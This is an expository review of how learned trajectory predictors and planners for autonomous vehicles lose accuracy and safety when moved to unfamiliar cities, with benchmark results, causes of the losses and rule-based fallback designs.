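# Learned trajectory predictors in unfamiliar cities, and planners that fall back on rules

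## What a trajectory predictor does and what counts as an unfamiliar city

A self-driving car chooses its path several seconds ahead, and whether that path is safe depends on where everyone else will be by then. A trajectory predictor uses the recent movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians to forecast their paths over the next few seconds. Another component, the planner, chooses the path of the self-driving car, which engineers call the ego vehicle. Most predictors and many planners are now neural networks trained on traffic recorded in a handful of cities. When a fleet expands to other cities, the streets and the habits of drivers may differ from anything in the recordings.

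### From sensor data to a chosen path

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a Boston junction to make an unprotected left turn, which means crossing oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. One car is approaching from the opposite direction, and a pedestrian is standing at the crossing on the street the ego vehicle will enter.

Perception software turns camera and lidar (laser ranging) data into tracks, which give each road user's position, heading and speed, typically ten times a second. A map adds lane centre lines, road edges and crossings. The predictor receives the last few seconds of tracks together with the map. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) surveys predictor designs. In one common design among them, the network converts each road user and each piece of the map into a list of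 numbers, then computes how relevant each one is to each of the others. The forecast for an oncoming car might depend heavily on the lane it occupies, a little on a pedestrian and hardly at all on a parked van.

The predictor outputs a series of future positions for each road user. The planner searches for a path that stays clear of those positions, and a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration. The cycle repeats with new observations a fraction of a second later.

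Predictors give several forecasts for each road user, with a probability for each forecast, because a single one would serve the planner badly. The oncoming driver may carry straight on or may slow down and turn off, and a network trained to give one answer tends towards the average of the two, a path that no driver would take. *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on one such predictor, describes the benchmark run by the robotaxi company Waymo, which requires six forecasts per road user. Forecasts for different road users also have to fit together. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a car that pulls into a street only once an approaching car has begun to turn off it. Separate forecasts for the two cars could each look sensible and still put both in the same place at the same time.

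### Predicting others and planning for the ego vehicle

A predictor estimates what other people will do, and it can leave several possibilities open. A planner must choose a single course of action for the ego vehicle, which also has a destination to reach.

Prediction and planning are nevertheless similar tasks for a neural network, because both take a traffic scene as input and produce a path as output. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) treats planning as predicting where a human driver in the ego vehicle's seat would go next, given the scene and the intended route, so its network can serve as predictor or planner. Industry also combines the tasks. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a single component forecasts the movements of other road users and generates candidate paths for the car, and a separate onboard layer checks those paths.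 A weakness in forecasting unfamiliar traffic can therefore also be a weakness in planning.

Networks of both kinds usually learn by imitation. Engineers show the network a moment from a recorded drive, let it produce a path, and adjust the network to bring that path closer to the one the driver took. The next few seconds of the recording supply the correct answer, so nobody has to label it by hand.

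Recorded drivers rarely leave the road or hit anything, so the network sees almost no examples of breaking the rules. Patrikar and colleagues point out that nothing in the training teaches the rules directly. The recordings also show few recoveries from mistakes. If the network steers slightly wide, the car reaches a position that the human driver never occupied, the next output is a little worse, and the error grows.

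### Measuring a forecast

The usual yardstick is distance. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance in metres between the forecast positions and the actual ones, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment of the forecast. Suppose that the oncoming car in Boston slowed and turned off, and that the predictor had offered two forecasts:

| Forecast | Error at 1 s | Error at 2 s | Error at 3 s | ADE | FDE |
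|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries straight on (probability 0.7) | 1 m | 3 m | 8 m | 4 m | 8 m |
| Slows and turns off (probability 0.3) | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |

The minADE is the ADE of the best forecast, here 1 metre. That is a good score, even though the model's preferred forecast ended 8 metres from the car's actual position. The score also does not reflect the direction of the mistake. Here the ego vehicle would have waited for a car that was never going to cross its path. If the oncoming car had gone straight while the model favoured the turn, the distances could have been the same, but the ego vehicle might have pulled out in front of it. Comparing minADE figures also requires care, because adding a forecast can lower the minimum but never raise it.

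Researchers therefore report safety measures as well as distances. For predictors, Ettinger and colleagues define the collision rate as the share of most probable forecasts that run into another road user. For planners, the rate is based on crashes of the simulated ego vehicle, and some benchmarks count only those that are its fault. The off-road rate is the share of paths that leave the drivable area, but its definition also varies. According to Wang and colleagues, the Argoverse benchmark checks only the end of each path, so a forecast that cuts across a pavement and returns to the road is not counted as off-road.

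### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and the tester compares it with the path the human driver took. The ego vehicle follows the human's path whatever the planner proposes. In a closed-loop test, the planner steers the ego vehicle in simulation, so a poor decision changes what the planner sees afterwards. The other road users may replay their recorded movements or react to the ego vehicle.

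Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same planners differently. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) compared the UrbanDriver network with a simple planner that follows the lane centre and uses a formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, to set its speed from the gap to the car in front. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored 0.90 in open loop and the simple planner 0.30. In closed loop with reactive traffic, the network scored 0.67 and the simple planner 0.76. The simulated cars in that test used much the same formula, which may have favoured the simple planner, but it also scored higher, by 0.73 to 0.68, when the other cars replayed the recording.

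Newer models still do much worse when driving in simulation than when planning from recorded frames. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading networks that plan directly from camera images. On single recorded frames, four of them planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When the same four drove the turns in three simulators, under a more lenient pass rule, they completed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator. In about nine of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle. Small heading errors inside the junction were often enough to send it off the road.

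Open-loop scores still carry some information. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that a newer open-loop score, which includes safety and progress, ranked eight methods in nearly the same order as a closed-loop benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.90), although eight is a small sample. Earlier work had found no reliable link for ADE and FDE. *ContinualDrive* (2026) illustrates the risk of approving software on distance error alone. Two tests of this kind would between them have passed 7 of 12 updates to one planner, but all seven scored below the original in closed loop, three of them by a statistically detectable margin. Closed-loop results are better evidence about driving, but they are not proof, because they depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces cameras, tyres and other people.

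### The recordings and the cities behind them

Most of the evidence on transfer between cities comes from four families of public datasets. Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan for testing planners. It is much larger than *nuScenes*, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) released earlier. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) present the later of Argoverse's two versions in *Argoverse 2*, and Ettinger and colleagues describe the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

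| Dataset | Hours | Cities | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,282 | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Plan for the ego vehicle, in open and closed loop |
| nuScenes | 5.5 | Boston, Singapore | Forecast 6 s |
| Argoverse 1 | 320 | Miami, Pittsburgh | Forecast 3 s from 2 s of tracks |
| Argoverse 2 | 763 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington D.C. | Forecast 6 s from 5 s of tracks |
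| Waymo Open Motion | 574 | Six US cities | Forecast 8 s from 1 s of tracks |

A dataset can contain many hours of driving but little variety. One from the ride-hailing company Lyft holds 1,118 hours, all from one 10-kilometre stretch of road. The scenes in these datasets are also not a fair sample of driving. Cars mostly go straight at a steady speed, so the Argoverse 2 and Waymo teams searched their logs for turns, merges and close encounters. The nuPlan team left out heavy rain and night, so its city comparisons concern fair-weather daytime traffic.

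People in Singapore drive on the left and cross oncoming traffic when they turn right, so a network trained in Boston has learned the wrong side for oncoming cars. Junctions also differ. *NuPlan* (2021) mentions Las Vegas intersections with up to eight parallel lanes in each direction, and *CAMNet* (2025) notes that roundabouts are less frequent in the United States, the only country in Argoverse 2, than in European cities. The mix of traffic varies even within one country. Wilson and colleagues found motorcycles and mopeds 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit. Local customs vary too, and are harder to see on a map. Boston drivers like to double-park, and Pittsburgh has its own order of precedence for left turns, so a predictor trained elsewhere can be wrong about who goes first there even if the lane markings are the same.

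Wang and colleagues would call Miami's mopeds a covariate shift, which is a change in the network's inputs. They would call Pittsburgh's left turns a concept shift, which is a change in what happens next given the same input. The distinction matters in practice because a system that checks only for unusual inputs can miss a junction that looks familiar but where people behave differently.

### Out-of-distribution scenes and epistemic uncertainty

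*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) defines an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) when conditions differ from those represented in the training data. Inputs like the training data are in-distribution. Researchers often use the city as a stand-in for this difference, because it is easy to train on some cities and hold out another. Patrikar and colleagues treat Boston as in-distribution and Singapore as OOD. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner only on Las Vegas and saw its scores drop in the other three cities. Testing in a new place without further training there is called zero-shot transfer.

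A new city is a rough stand-in for unfamiliar scenes. Many streets in Pittsburgh would be easy for a network trained in Las Vegas, and a burning vehicle is unusual in both cities. Averaging a model's performance over a whole new city mixes ordinary scenes with strange ones, which can hide how badly the model does in the strange ones.

A model's forecasts should be less certain in an unfamiliar scene, but there are two kinds of uncertainty. The driver approaching the Boston junction may not have decided yet whether to let the ego vehicle go, and more recordings of left turns would not resolve that. The other kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little relevant data, and more recordings of similar scenes would reduce it. Forecast probabilities do not separate the two. An even split between "goes" and "waits" could reflect thousands of similar encounters that ended both ways, or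 almost no relevant data.

### Three meanings of fallback

A fallback is what a system uses when its learned model is no longer considered reliable. Engineers use the term for arrangements that work in quite different ways.

The fallback can happen inside the model. Patrikar and colleagues combine the network's preferences among candidate paths with those of a planner built on ranked traffic rules. The rules get more weight as the scene looks less like the training data. They describe this as a "smooth fallback to a rule-based planner", with no abrupt switch between the two systems. At the Boston junction, the ego vehicle would choose a path closer to the one the rule-based planner would choose.

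Other designs transfer control from the learned controller to a separate safety controller. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one in which switching logic computes which states the vehicle could reach in the next short interval and makes the transfer if any of them is dangerous. The trip can continue afterwards if the switch happens while the safety controller still has a safe option.

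Fallback can also mean giving up the trip and bringing the car to a safe stop. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives a vacant road shoulder as an example of where a vehicle might park when its original task becomes unsafe. The car has to find such a place and reach it, so braking alone isn't enough. A car halfway through a left turn has no such place, and stopping there would block the oncoming lane.

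## How much accuracy and safety learned models lose in a new city

The need for a fallback depends on how much worse a learned model performs in a city where it wasn't trained. Several groups have measured this by training a model in some places and testing it in others. Error rose by about 10% in some tests and more than tripled in others. This range is partly due to real differences between cities and partly due to the design of the tests.

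### Planners tested across the nuPlan cities

In 2024 Karnchanachari and colleagues trained the UrbanDriver network on recordings from Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four nuPlan cities. Higher scores are better.

| Test city | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars replay the recording | Closed loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
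| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Averaged over the three unfamiliar cities, the open-loop score fell by 54% and the closed-loop score with reactive traffic by 42%. The two drops differed most in Boston, where the planner's score fell by 0.34 in open loop but only 0.07 in closed loop.

Part of the explanation is how nuPlan computes the two scores. In open loop, a scene scores zero if the planned paths end up too far from the human driver's too often. Otherwise the score depends on errors in position and heading. A planner that waits at a Boston junction where the human driver went ahead can score zero for the scene, even if waiting was safe. The closed-loop score doesn't depend on the human's path. A scene can score zero if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in oncoming lanes or fails to make progress. If it avoids all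 of these, the score is a weighted average of its safety margin to other road users, progress, respect for the speed limit and comfort. A planner with habits learned in another city can therefore do tolerably well in closed loop if those habits are harmless.

The closed-loop score also started lower, at only 0.57 even in Las Vegas, because small errors accumulate once the planner is steering. So the smaller percentage drop does not show that closed-loop driving transfers better, and the Singapore score of 0.18 is very poor. Karnchanachari and colleagues call the correlation between the two kinds of score relatively weak, although both rank the four cities in the same order.

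The difficulty of driving in Boston is unlikely to be the main reason for a low score there, although the experiment includes no planner trained in Boston for comparison. The version of UrbanDriver trained on all of nuPlan scored 0.90 in open loop on the general benchmark, which would be difficult if the other three cities were inherently so much harder than Las Vegas.

In a newer nuPlan experiment, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026, *To Route or to Adapt?*) fine-tuned an existing planner on three of the four cities and tested it in the fourth. With Singapore as the fourth city, the open-loop error fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres. In closed loop with reactive traffic, however, the score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and the drivable-area score from 0.97 to 0.76. The fine-tuned planner did worse than the original in all four cities, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

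The error measure probably accounts for some of the contradiction. Li and colleagues measured the planned path's greatest sideways distance from the line of the lane the car starts in. A correct turn increases that distance, while driving straight on or hardly moving keeps it low. Another modified planner in the same paper had a low error while travelling only 12 metres in eight seconds. The nuPlan experiment shows that training on several other cities can make a planner score better on this measure in a new city while driving worse. It does not measure how much worse a planner does on entering Singapore, because it compares one planner before and after fine-tuning.

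### Predictors compared with locally trained ones

To tell whether a city is unfamiliar to a model or just difficult, researchers can train a model in each city and test every model in all of them. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) did this for trajectory predictors, training AutoBot, a small predictor, separately on 10,000 examples each from Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore in nuPlan. Its error measure is the final distance error of the best of six forecasts plus a penalty of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave that forecast. The penalty is larger when the model gave its best forecast a low probability.

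| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Models in the same column can be compared fairly because they were evaluated on the same test. In Pittsburgh, the Boston-trained predictor had an error of 4.1, 71% higher than the local model's 2.4. In Boston, the Pittsburgh-trained predictor's error was only 23% higher than the local model's.

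Drivers in both cities keep to the right, and nuPlan's makers recorded and processed the data from both in the same way, so neither the side of the road nor a change of dataset can explain these losses. The Boston-trained predictor fell further behind the local model in Pittsburgh (by 1.7) than in Singapore (by 1.3).

Driving side probably still matters. The Singapore-trained predictor was the worst of the three in both American cities, and Feng and colleagues attribute its poor average to left-hand traffic. But a company that expands only within the United States is unlikely to avoid losing accuracy in new cities. The exact size of the losses is less certain, because the results come from one small network trained on a modest amount of data and have no error bars.

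### Moving to another dataset

A new dataset usually covers new cities, but its data also differs in other ways. Argoverse 2, nuScenes and the Waymo dataset provide different lengths of past movement and space their map points differently, and only Waymo gives the size of each vehicle. Errors also grow with forecast length, so a final error at three seconds is not comparable to one at eight seconds.

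Feng and colleagues removed as many of these differences as they could by converting all three datasets to a common format, with two seconds of past movement, six seconds to forecast and map points half a metre apart. Then they trained three predictors on each dataset. The figures below are minADE in metres for MTR, the largest of the three.

| Trained on | Examples | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
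|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 1.06 | 1.85 | 2.85 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Waymo | 1.8 million | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| All three | 2 million | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

On the Waymo test, the nuScenes-trained model had more than three and a half times the error of the Waymo-trained one. On the nuScenes test, the Waymo-trained model was only 10% worse than the nuScenes-trained one. That small gap reflects the size of the nuScenes training set as much as how well the Waymo-trained model transfers. The nuScenes-trained model is a weak baseline because it had only 32,000 training examples, while the Waymo-trained model had over fifty times as much data.

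Switching datasets reduced forecast accuracy less for pedestrians than for vehicles. When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on Argoverse 2 and tested it on Waymo, its minADE was 96% higher for vehicles and 49% higher for pedestrians than that of the version trained on Waymo.

Even with a common format, these transfers change more than the city. The teams behind the datasets chose their scenes differently and used different systems to track road users, and Feng and colleagues accept that differences in annotation noise may remain, which is why they ran the separate city-by-city test inside nuPlan. The transfers also don't treat driving side consistently. Waymo and Argoverse 2 are both all-American, so transfer between them involves no switch, whereas nuScenes contains driving on both sides.

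Training on all three datasets gave the best or equal-best result on every test, and it put MTR at the top of the public nuScenes leaderboard at the time. But the combined training set includes recordings from the same source as each test, so these results don't prove that more data solves the transfer problem.

A smaller experiment by Feng and colleagues is more informative about transfer because it keeps the amount of training data equal. They trained AutoBot on 30,000 random examples from one dataset at a time. On the Argoverse 2 test, the Waymo-trained version had an error of 4.04 and the nuScenes-trained version 4.48, using the same measure as in the city-by-city test. The Waymo-trained version also did better on the nuScenes test, with an error of 4.42 compared with 4.67 for the Argoverse 2-trained version.

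They attribute this to the variety of the Waymo data, which has about twice as large a share of turns as either of the other datasets. Only 24% of its paths fall into the easiest category, where extrapolating a car's current motion gives a fairly good forecast, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. Variety helped only modestly. The same number of local examples helped considerably more, giving errors of 2.90 on Argoverse 2 and 3.38 on nuScenes.

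The combined data helped most with manoeuvres that are rare in nuScenes. On the nuScenes test, MTR's error fell from 8.13 to 2.98 for right-hand U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 for straight driving. On the paths that extrapolation forecasts worst, two million examples reduced the error only from 4.25 to 4.20.

### Planners that use camera images

The predictors above receive finished tracks and a map. A planner that works directly from cameras must also handle streets that look different, so its performance can drop further in a new city.

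Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the CityTransfer benchmark in *CityGen* to measure how much accuracy and safety learned models lose in a new city. They train networks only on the Singapore scenes in nuScenes, test them in Boston, and compare them with reference networks trained on both cities.

| Task and measure | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects: mean average precision (higher is better) | 16.45 | 10.18 |
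| Labelling the scene from above: overlap with the correct labels, % (higher is better) | 76.01 | 43.47 |
| Planning: average distance error (lower is better) | 0.871 m | 1.045 m |
| Planning: collision rate (lower is better) | 0.373% | 0.442% |

The networks lost much more accuracy in perception than in planning. Overlap with the correct labels fell by 43%, while the planner's distance error rose by 20%.

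The new city accounts for only part of this gap. The reference networks had 28,130 training samples and the Singapore networks 12,435, so their training data differed in amount as well as origin. Another result in the paper suggests that the amount matters. When Qian and colleagues halved the training data for their own improved system, its distance error rose by 0.13 metres, close to the 0.17-metre gap in the table. They also describe the reference networks as trained on the full dataset, although they call the Boston test set held out. If any test scenes did appear in the training data, the gap would look larger than it is.

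The collision figures are even weaker evidence. Halving the data lowered the improved system's collision rate from 0.350% to 0.333%, and several systems trained without Boston labels had fewer collisions than the reference. With that much variation, a difference of 0.07 percentage points is too small to support a conclusion about safety.

The size of the loss also depends on how engineers pretrain the planner's image network. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained and tested planners in strictly separate cities, using nuScenes and NAVSIM, another planning benchmark. They kept the planner's design fixed and changed only the pretraining. With pretraining on labelled photographs, performance dropped significantly in new cities, especially where driving conventions changed. Self-supervised pretraining, which needs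 no labels, consistently made the planners more robust.

nuScenes covers only Boston and Singapore, where traffic drives on opposite sides of the road, so every test between its cities also changes the driving side. This includes CityTransfer, so its results cannot show how a camera-based planner would perform when moved between two cities with the same driving side.

*Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) includes a pair of cities of each kind. The researchers fine-tuned three vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to plan the next three seconds from front-camera images. Models trained in Boston had an ADE of about 2 metres there and 4.5 to 5.0 metres in Singapore. Models trained in Pittsburgh had an ADE of about 2 metres there and 4.7 to 5.1 metres in Miami.

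At face value, moving a model between US cities, which all drive on the right, was as damaging as moving it to a city that drives on the left, but one of the paper's examples gives a reason for caution.

### How a measured gap can mislead

The example comes from a main road in Miami. The human driver's path ended about 27 metres ahead, while the planner's ended about 15 metres to the side, a final error of 31.1 metres. The error came from mismatched coordinate axes, not from mistaking the road for a turning. The *y* axis points forward in nuScenes, but the *x* axis does in Argoverse 2. The planners for Argoverse 2 had started from a version trained on nuScenes, and this one still used the nuScenes convention.

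Most of the error in this scene is better described as a mismatch between file formats than as the effect of a change of city, which is how Cui and colleagues present it. Swapping the axes would make the path point roughly the right way and stop about 12 metres short, which is still a serious driving error but a much smaller one. Further training on Pittsburgh data alone, with none from Miami, also turned the path the right way and cut the error to 7.3 metres.

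They chose this scene partly because the unadapted planner did so badly in it, and they do not say how many other scenes have the same fault. Even a few errors of that size would noticeably raise an average of 5 metres, so the Pittsburgh–Miami figures are poor evidence of the effect of changing cities. UrbanDriver's nuPlan scores in Boston and Pittsburgh, and AutoBot's nuPlan errors when moved between those two cities, are better evidence of the losses when the driving side stays the same.

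The gap, meaning the error in the new city minus the error at home, can also mislead, because it can shrink when the model gets worse at home. One planner in the study, built on Qwen2-VL, had an ADE of 4.95 metres in Miami and a gap of 3.14 metres. More training on Pittsburgh data reduced the gap to 1.40 metres, but the error rose to 5.15 metres in Miami and roughly doubled in Pittsburgh. When Cui and colleagues instead trained a planner in Miami and tested it in Pittsburgh, the gap was just 0.71 metres, because the planner's error in Miami was already 10.9 metres.

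Percentages have a similar weakness, since a small error in the home city makes any increase look large. Cui and colleagues open their paper with a 653% rise in error, from 0.15 metres in Boston to 1.13 metres in Singapore. In their main results for the same two cities, the rise is about 130–145%. The errors in metres for both cities are more useful than either percentage.

Differences in tracking quality can also be mistaken for differences between cities. nuPlan's tracks come from software that processes each recording afterwards and can use later frames to correct earlier ones, which a car on the road cannot do. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the positions and sizes of other road users to imitate live tracking, UrbanDriver's closed-loop score fell from 0.67 to 0.64 with no change of city. This drop is small compared with the one in Singapore, but it is almost half of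 the 0.07 that the Las Vegas planner lost in Boston.

Some tests err in the other direction by hiding a weakness. Cui and colleagues found that when they gave their planners the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead as text, the planners stopped using the cameras. Replacing every image with plain grey changed the error by less than 1%. Unfamiliar streets could hardly have affected such a planner, so a small loss in a new city would not have shown how well its vision worked there. Cui and colleagues therefore removed these numbers from the text before their main tests.

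The choice of test scenes can matter more than the choice of city. Cui and colleagues also tested a Boston-trained planner on 100 German recordings from a dataset of unusual situations. Its ADE was 14.95 metres overall, about three times its error in Singapore, even though Germans drive on the right, as in Boston, and Singaporeans drive on the left. The error was 7.19 metres at intersections and 42.85 metres in the five night-time scenes. Because the planner faced a new country and rare conditions at once, the test can't show how much each contributed.

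## Why the losses occur

A learned model can do badly in a new city because the roads and traffic are unfamiliar, because people there respond differently to the same situation, or because the model has learned quirks of its training data. When a planner is steering, small errors can also build up and carry the car into positions missing from the training data. Controlled experiments support the effects of road shape and unfamiliar situations, and there is partial experimental evidence for the effect of data quirks. The effect of local yielding customs is still an inference. Compounding errors are easy to explain mathematically but hard to separate from everything else that changes in a new city.

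### Unfamiliar roads and traffic

The probability of seeing a traffic scene *x* followed by an outcome *y* is *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*). A covariate shift changes *p*(*x*), the mix of scenes, and a concept shift changes *p*(*y* | *x*), the behaviour in a given scene. New lane shapes, junction layouts and traffic densities are covariate shifts. They would not harm a model that had learned *p*(*y* | *x*) perfectly, but a real network is reliable only for scenes fairly close to its training examples.

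Ye, Zhou and Wang (*Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, 2023) tested the effect of road shape within a single dataset, Argoverse 1, so the sensors and file format stayed the same. They sorted its recordings into ten groups using 21 features, such as the angle at which a lane bends, then trained predictors on seven groups and tested them on the other three. HiVT's minADE rose from 0.76 to 0.86 metres, or 12.5%. LaneGCN, which makes more use of the relative positions of lanes, worsened by 7%.

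They then repeated the experiment, replacing each car's east–west and north–south position with its distance along a lane's centre line and its distance to the side of that line. In these coordinates, a car that follows a sharp bend has almost the same path as one on a straight road. HiVT's error rose by only 1.6% on the unfamiliar roads, though its error on familiar roads was slightly higher than before. Since only the coordinates had changed, road shape probably caused most of the original loss. However, the new coordinates also indicate which lane the car is probably following, and this information may be more useful on bends.

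A new city also contains familiar things in new combinations. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) gave each road user in a sample of Waymo data two labels. One described its own situation, including its speed, lane and distance from stop signs, and the other described the traffic around it, including how fast other vehicles were closing in. In the easier test, both labels had appeared in the predictor's training data, but never together. In the harder test, at least one label was new.

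Stoler and colleagues found that the error of the predictor they used, MTR, rose by 5.0% for new combinations and 14.7% for new situations. These figures average three distance measures. For new combinations, the average displacement error barely changed (0.2%), while the final displacement error rose by 7.8%. Both sets of test scenes were about 20% harder than the training scenes by a standard measure, but the researchers balanced the results across difficulty levels, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why error rose about three times as much for new situations as for new combinations. They also added small specialist modules, which a gating network weights according to the situation, and trained the predictor to estimate how hard each scene was. These changes reduced the increase in error to 2.8% for new combinations and 11.5% for new situations.

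### Different behaviour in the same situation

Suppose that a predictor learns from a city where drivers turning left go ahead of oncoming traffic in 10% of encounters. It then moves to one of two new cities:

- In the first city, the custom is the same but the junctions are curved. Recordings of curved junctions from anywhere with the same custom would help, and so would coordinates that follow the lane.
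- In the second city, the junctions are identical to those at home, but the turning driver goes first in 60% of encounters. More recordings from home would only make the predictor more certain of the wrong figure. If engineers mixed equal amounts of data from both cities, it would learn a figure of 35%, which is wrong in both. It needs local recordings and some input that distinguishes the two cities.

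A change in driving side seems to be of the second kind, and its effects can be severe. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a simulated run in Boston in which a driving policy from Singapore controlled four cars. The policy kept to the left, and after 3.6 seconds one car hit another head-on in the oncoming lane.

But whether driving side is a concept shift depends on what the network receives and what it has learned to do with it. The rule "keep right" is wrong in Singapore, but "follow the direction of the lane" is correct in both cities. *TerraZero* (2026) tested policies trained in simulation, with rewards for progress along the road and no human recordings to copy. A policy trained only on US maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and one whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. Driving on the other side of the road therefore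 need not be an obstacle, although this result may not carry over to networks that imitate human drivers.

Driving side does not explain all of the loss between Boston and Singapore either. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested SparseDrive, a camera-based planner trained in Boston, in three Singapore districts. Its distance error was 0.61 metres in Boston, 1.06 in One-North, 1.08 in Queenstown and 1.32 in Holland Village. Its collision rate was 0.45% in One-North but only 0.10% in Queenstown, even though people drive on the left in both. Chance may account for some of that difference, because nuScenes is a small dataset and collisions in it are rare.

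The evidence on yielding customs is much weaker. In *COTTA*, Park and Lim (2026) studied how the predictor QCNet transfers from US to Korean roads. They attribute the loss of accuracy to traffic patterns, infrastructure and driving behaviour together. An experiment to isolate yielding would have to compare junctions with the same layout and similar traffic, where only who usually goes first differs.

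### Features tied to a dataset

Two datasets can represent the same street differently. Argoverse 2 stores a straight stretch of lane as only a start point and an end point, while Waymo's dataset adds many points in between. A network that receives these points directly can learn to rely on their spacing, or on the typical noise in one company's tracking, though neither has anything to do with driving.

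*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes paths and lanes as smooth curves to try to remove such details. Its predictor, EP, replaces the 50 positions recorded over five seconds of movement with six control points that define a curve. This loses little information. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) reports that such curves matched eight-second vehicle paths in the Waymo data to within about 4 centimetres on average.

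The 2024 experiment compared EP with two predictors that use lists of points, Forecast-MAE and QCNet. EP has about 0.35 million parameters, Forecast-MAE 1.9 million and QCNet 7.6 million. All three were trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on both Argoverse 2 and Waymo. To make the datasets comparable, the researchers gave every predictor five seconds of past movement and scored its predictions for the next 4.1 seconds, which is all that remains of a 9.1-second Waymo recording. They kept only the map features available in both datasets, lane centre lines and crossings, and scored one road user per scene.

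Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) then reversed the direction in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, training on Waymo and testing on Argoverse 2. They gave QCNet a reduced map because of memory limits, so Yao later reran QCNet with a fuller one. The table gives minADE in metres for the best of six forecasts, using the later figures for the Waymo-trained models. EP-F and EP-Q are versions of EP that differ in their training.

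| Predictor | Trained on Argoverse 2, tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained on Argoverse 2, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.400 | 0.516 | 0.348 | 0.678 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.423 | 0.718 | 0.374 | 0.699 |
| EP-F | 0.476 | 0.608 | 0.369 | 0.687 |
| EP-Q | 0.491 | 0.530 | 0.359 | 0.611 |

When the four models were trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q had the highest error on that dataset but the second-lowest on Waymo. The ranking on familiar data was therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

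Part of EP-Q's advantage came from data augmentation, which here means learning from road users other than the one the benchmark scores. Forecast-MAE and EP-F make a single forecast for each of these others, as a side task. QCNet and EP-Q treat everyone equally and make six forecasts for each. The researchers also trained versions without any augmentation, which allows a rough separation of the two effects. These are the increases in error from Argoverse 2 to Waymo:

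| Data format | No augmentation | Others as a side task | Everyone treated equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | QCNet 49%, Forecast-MAE 61% | Forecast-MAE 70% | QCNet 29% |
| Curves | EP 30% | EP-F 28% | EP-Q 8% |

Treating all road users equally cut the increase by about 20 percentage points in both formats, while the side task made little difference to EP and didn't help Forecast-MAE. The evidence for augmentation is cleaner than the evidence for curves because it compares versions of the same network, whereas EP differs from the other networks in architecture as well as data format. EP is also much smaller, but size alone doesn't explain the result, since EP still transferred better when Yao and colleagues shrank the other two to a similar size.

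Another form of augmentation slightly harmed transfer. Adding mirror images of the training scenes reduced the error of EP-F's single preferred forecast by about 2 centimetres on Argoverse 2 but raised it by about 3 centimetres on Waymo.

In the other direction, from Waymo to Argoverse 2, curves lost most of their benefit. Without augmentation, error rose by 84% for both EP and QCNet. Treating all road users equally reduced EP's increase to 70% but raised QCNet's to 95%. Yao and colleagues called the result surprising because they had expected the larger Waymo dataset to produce models that transferred better.

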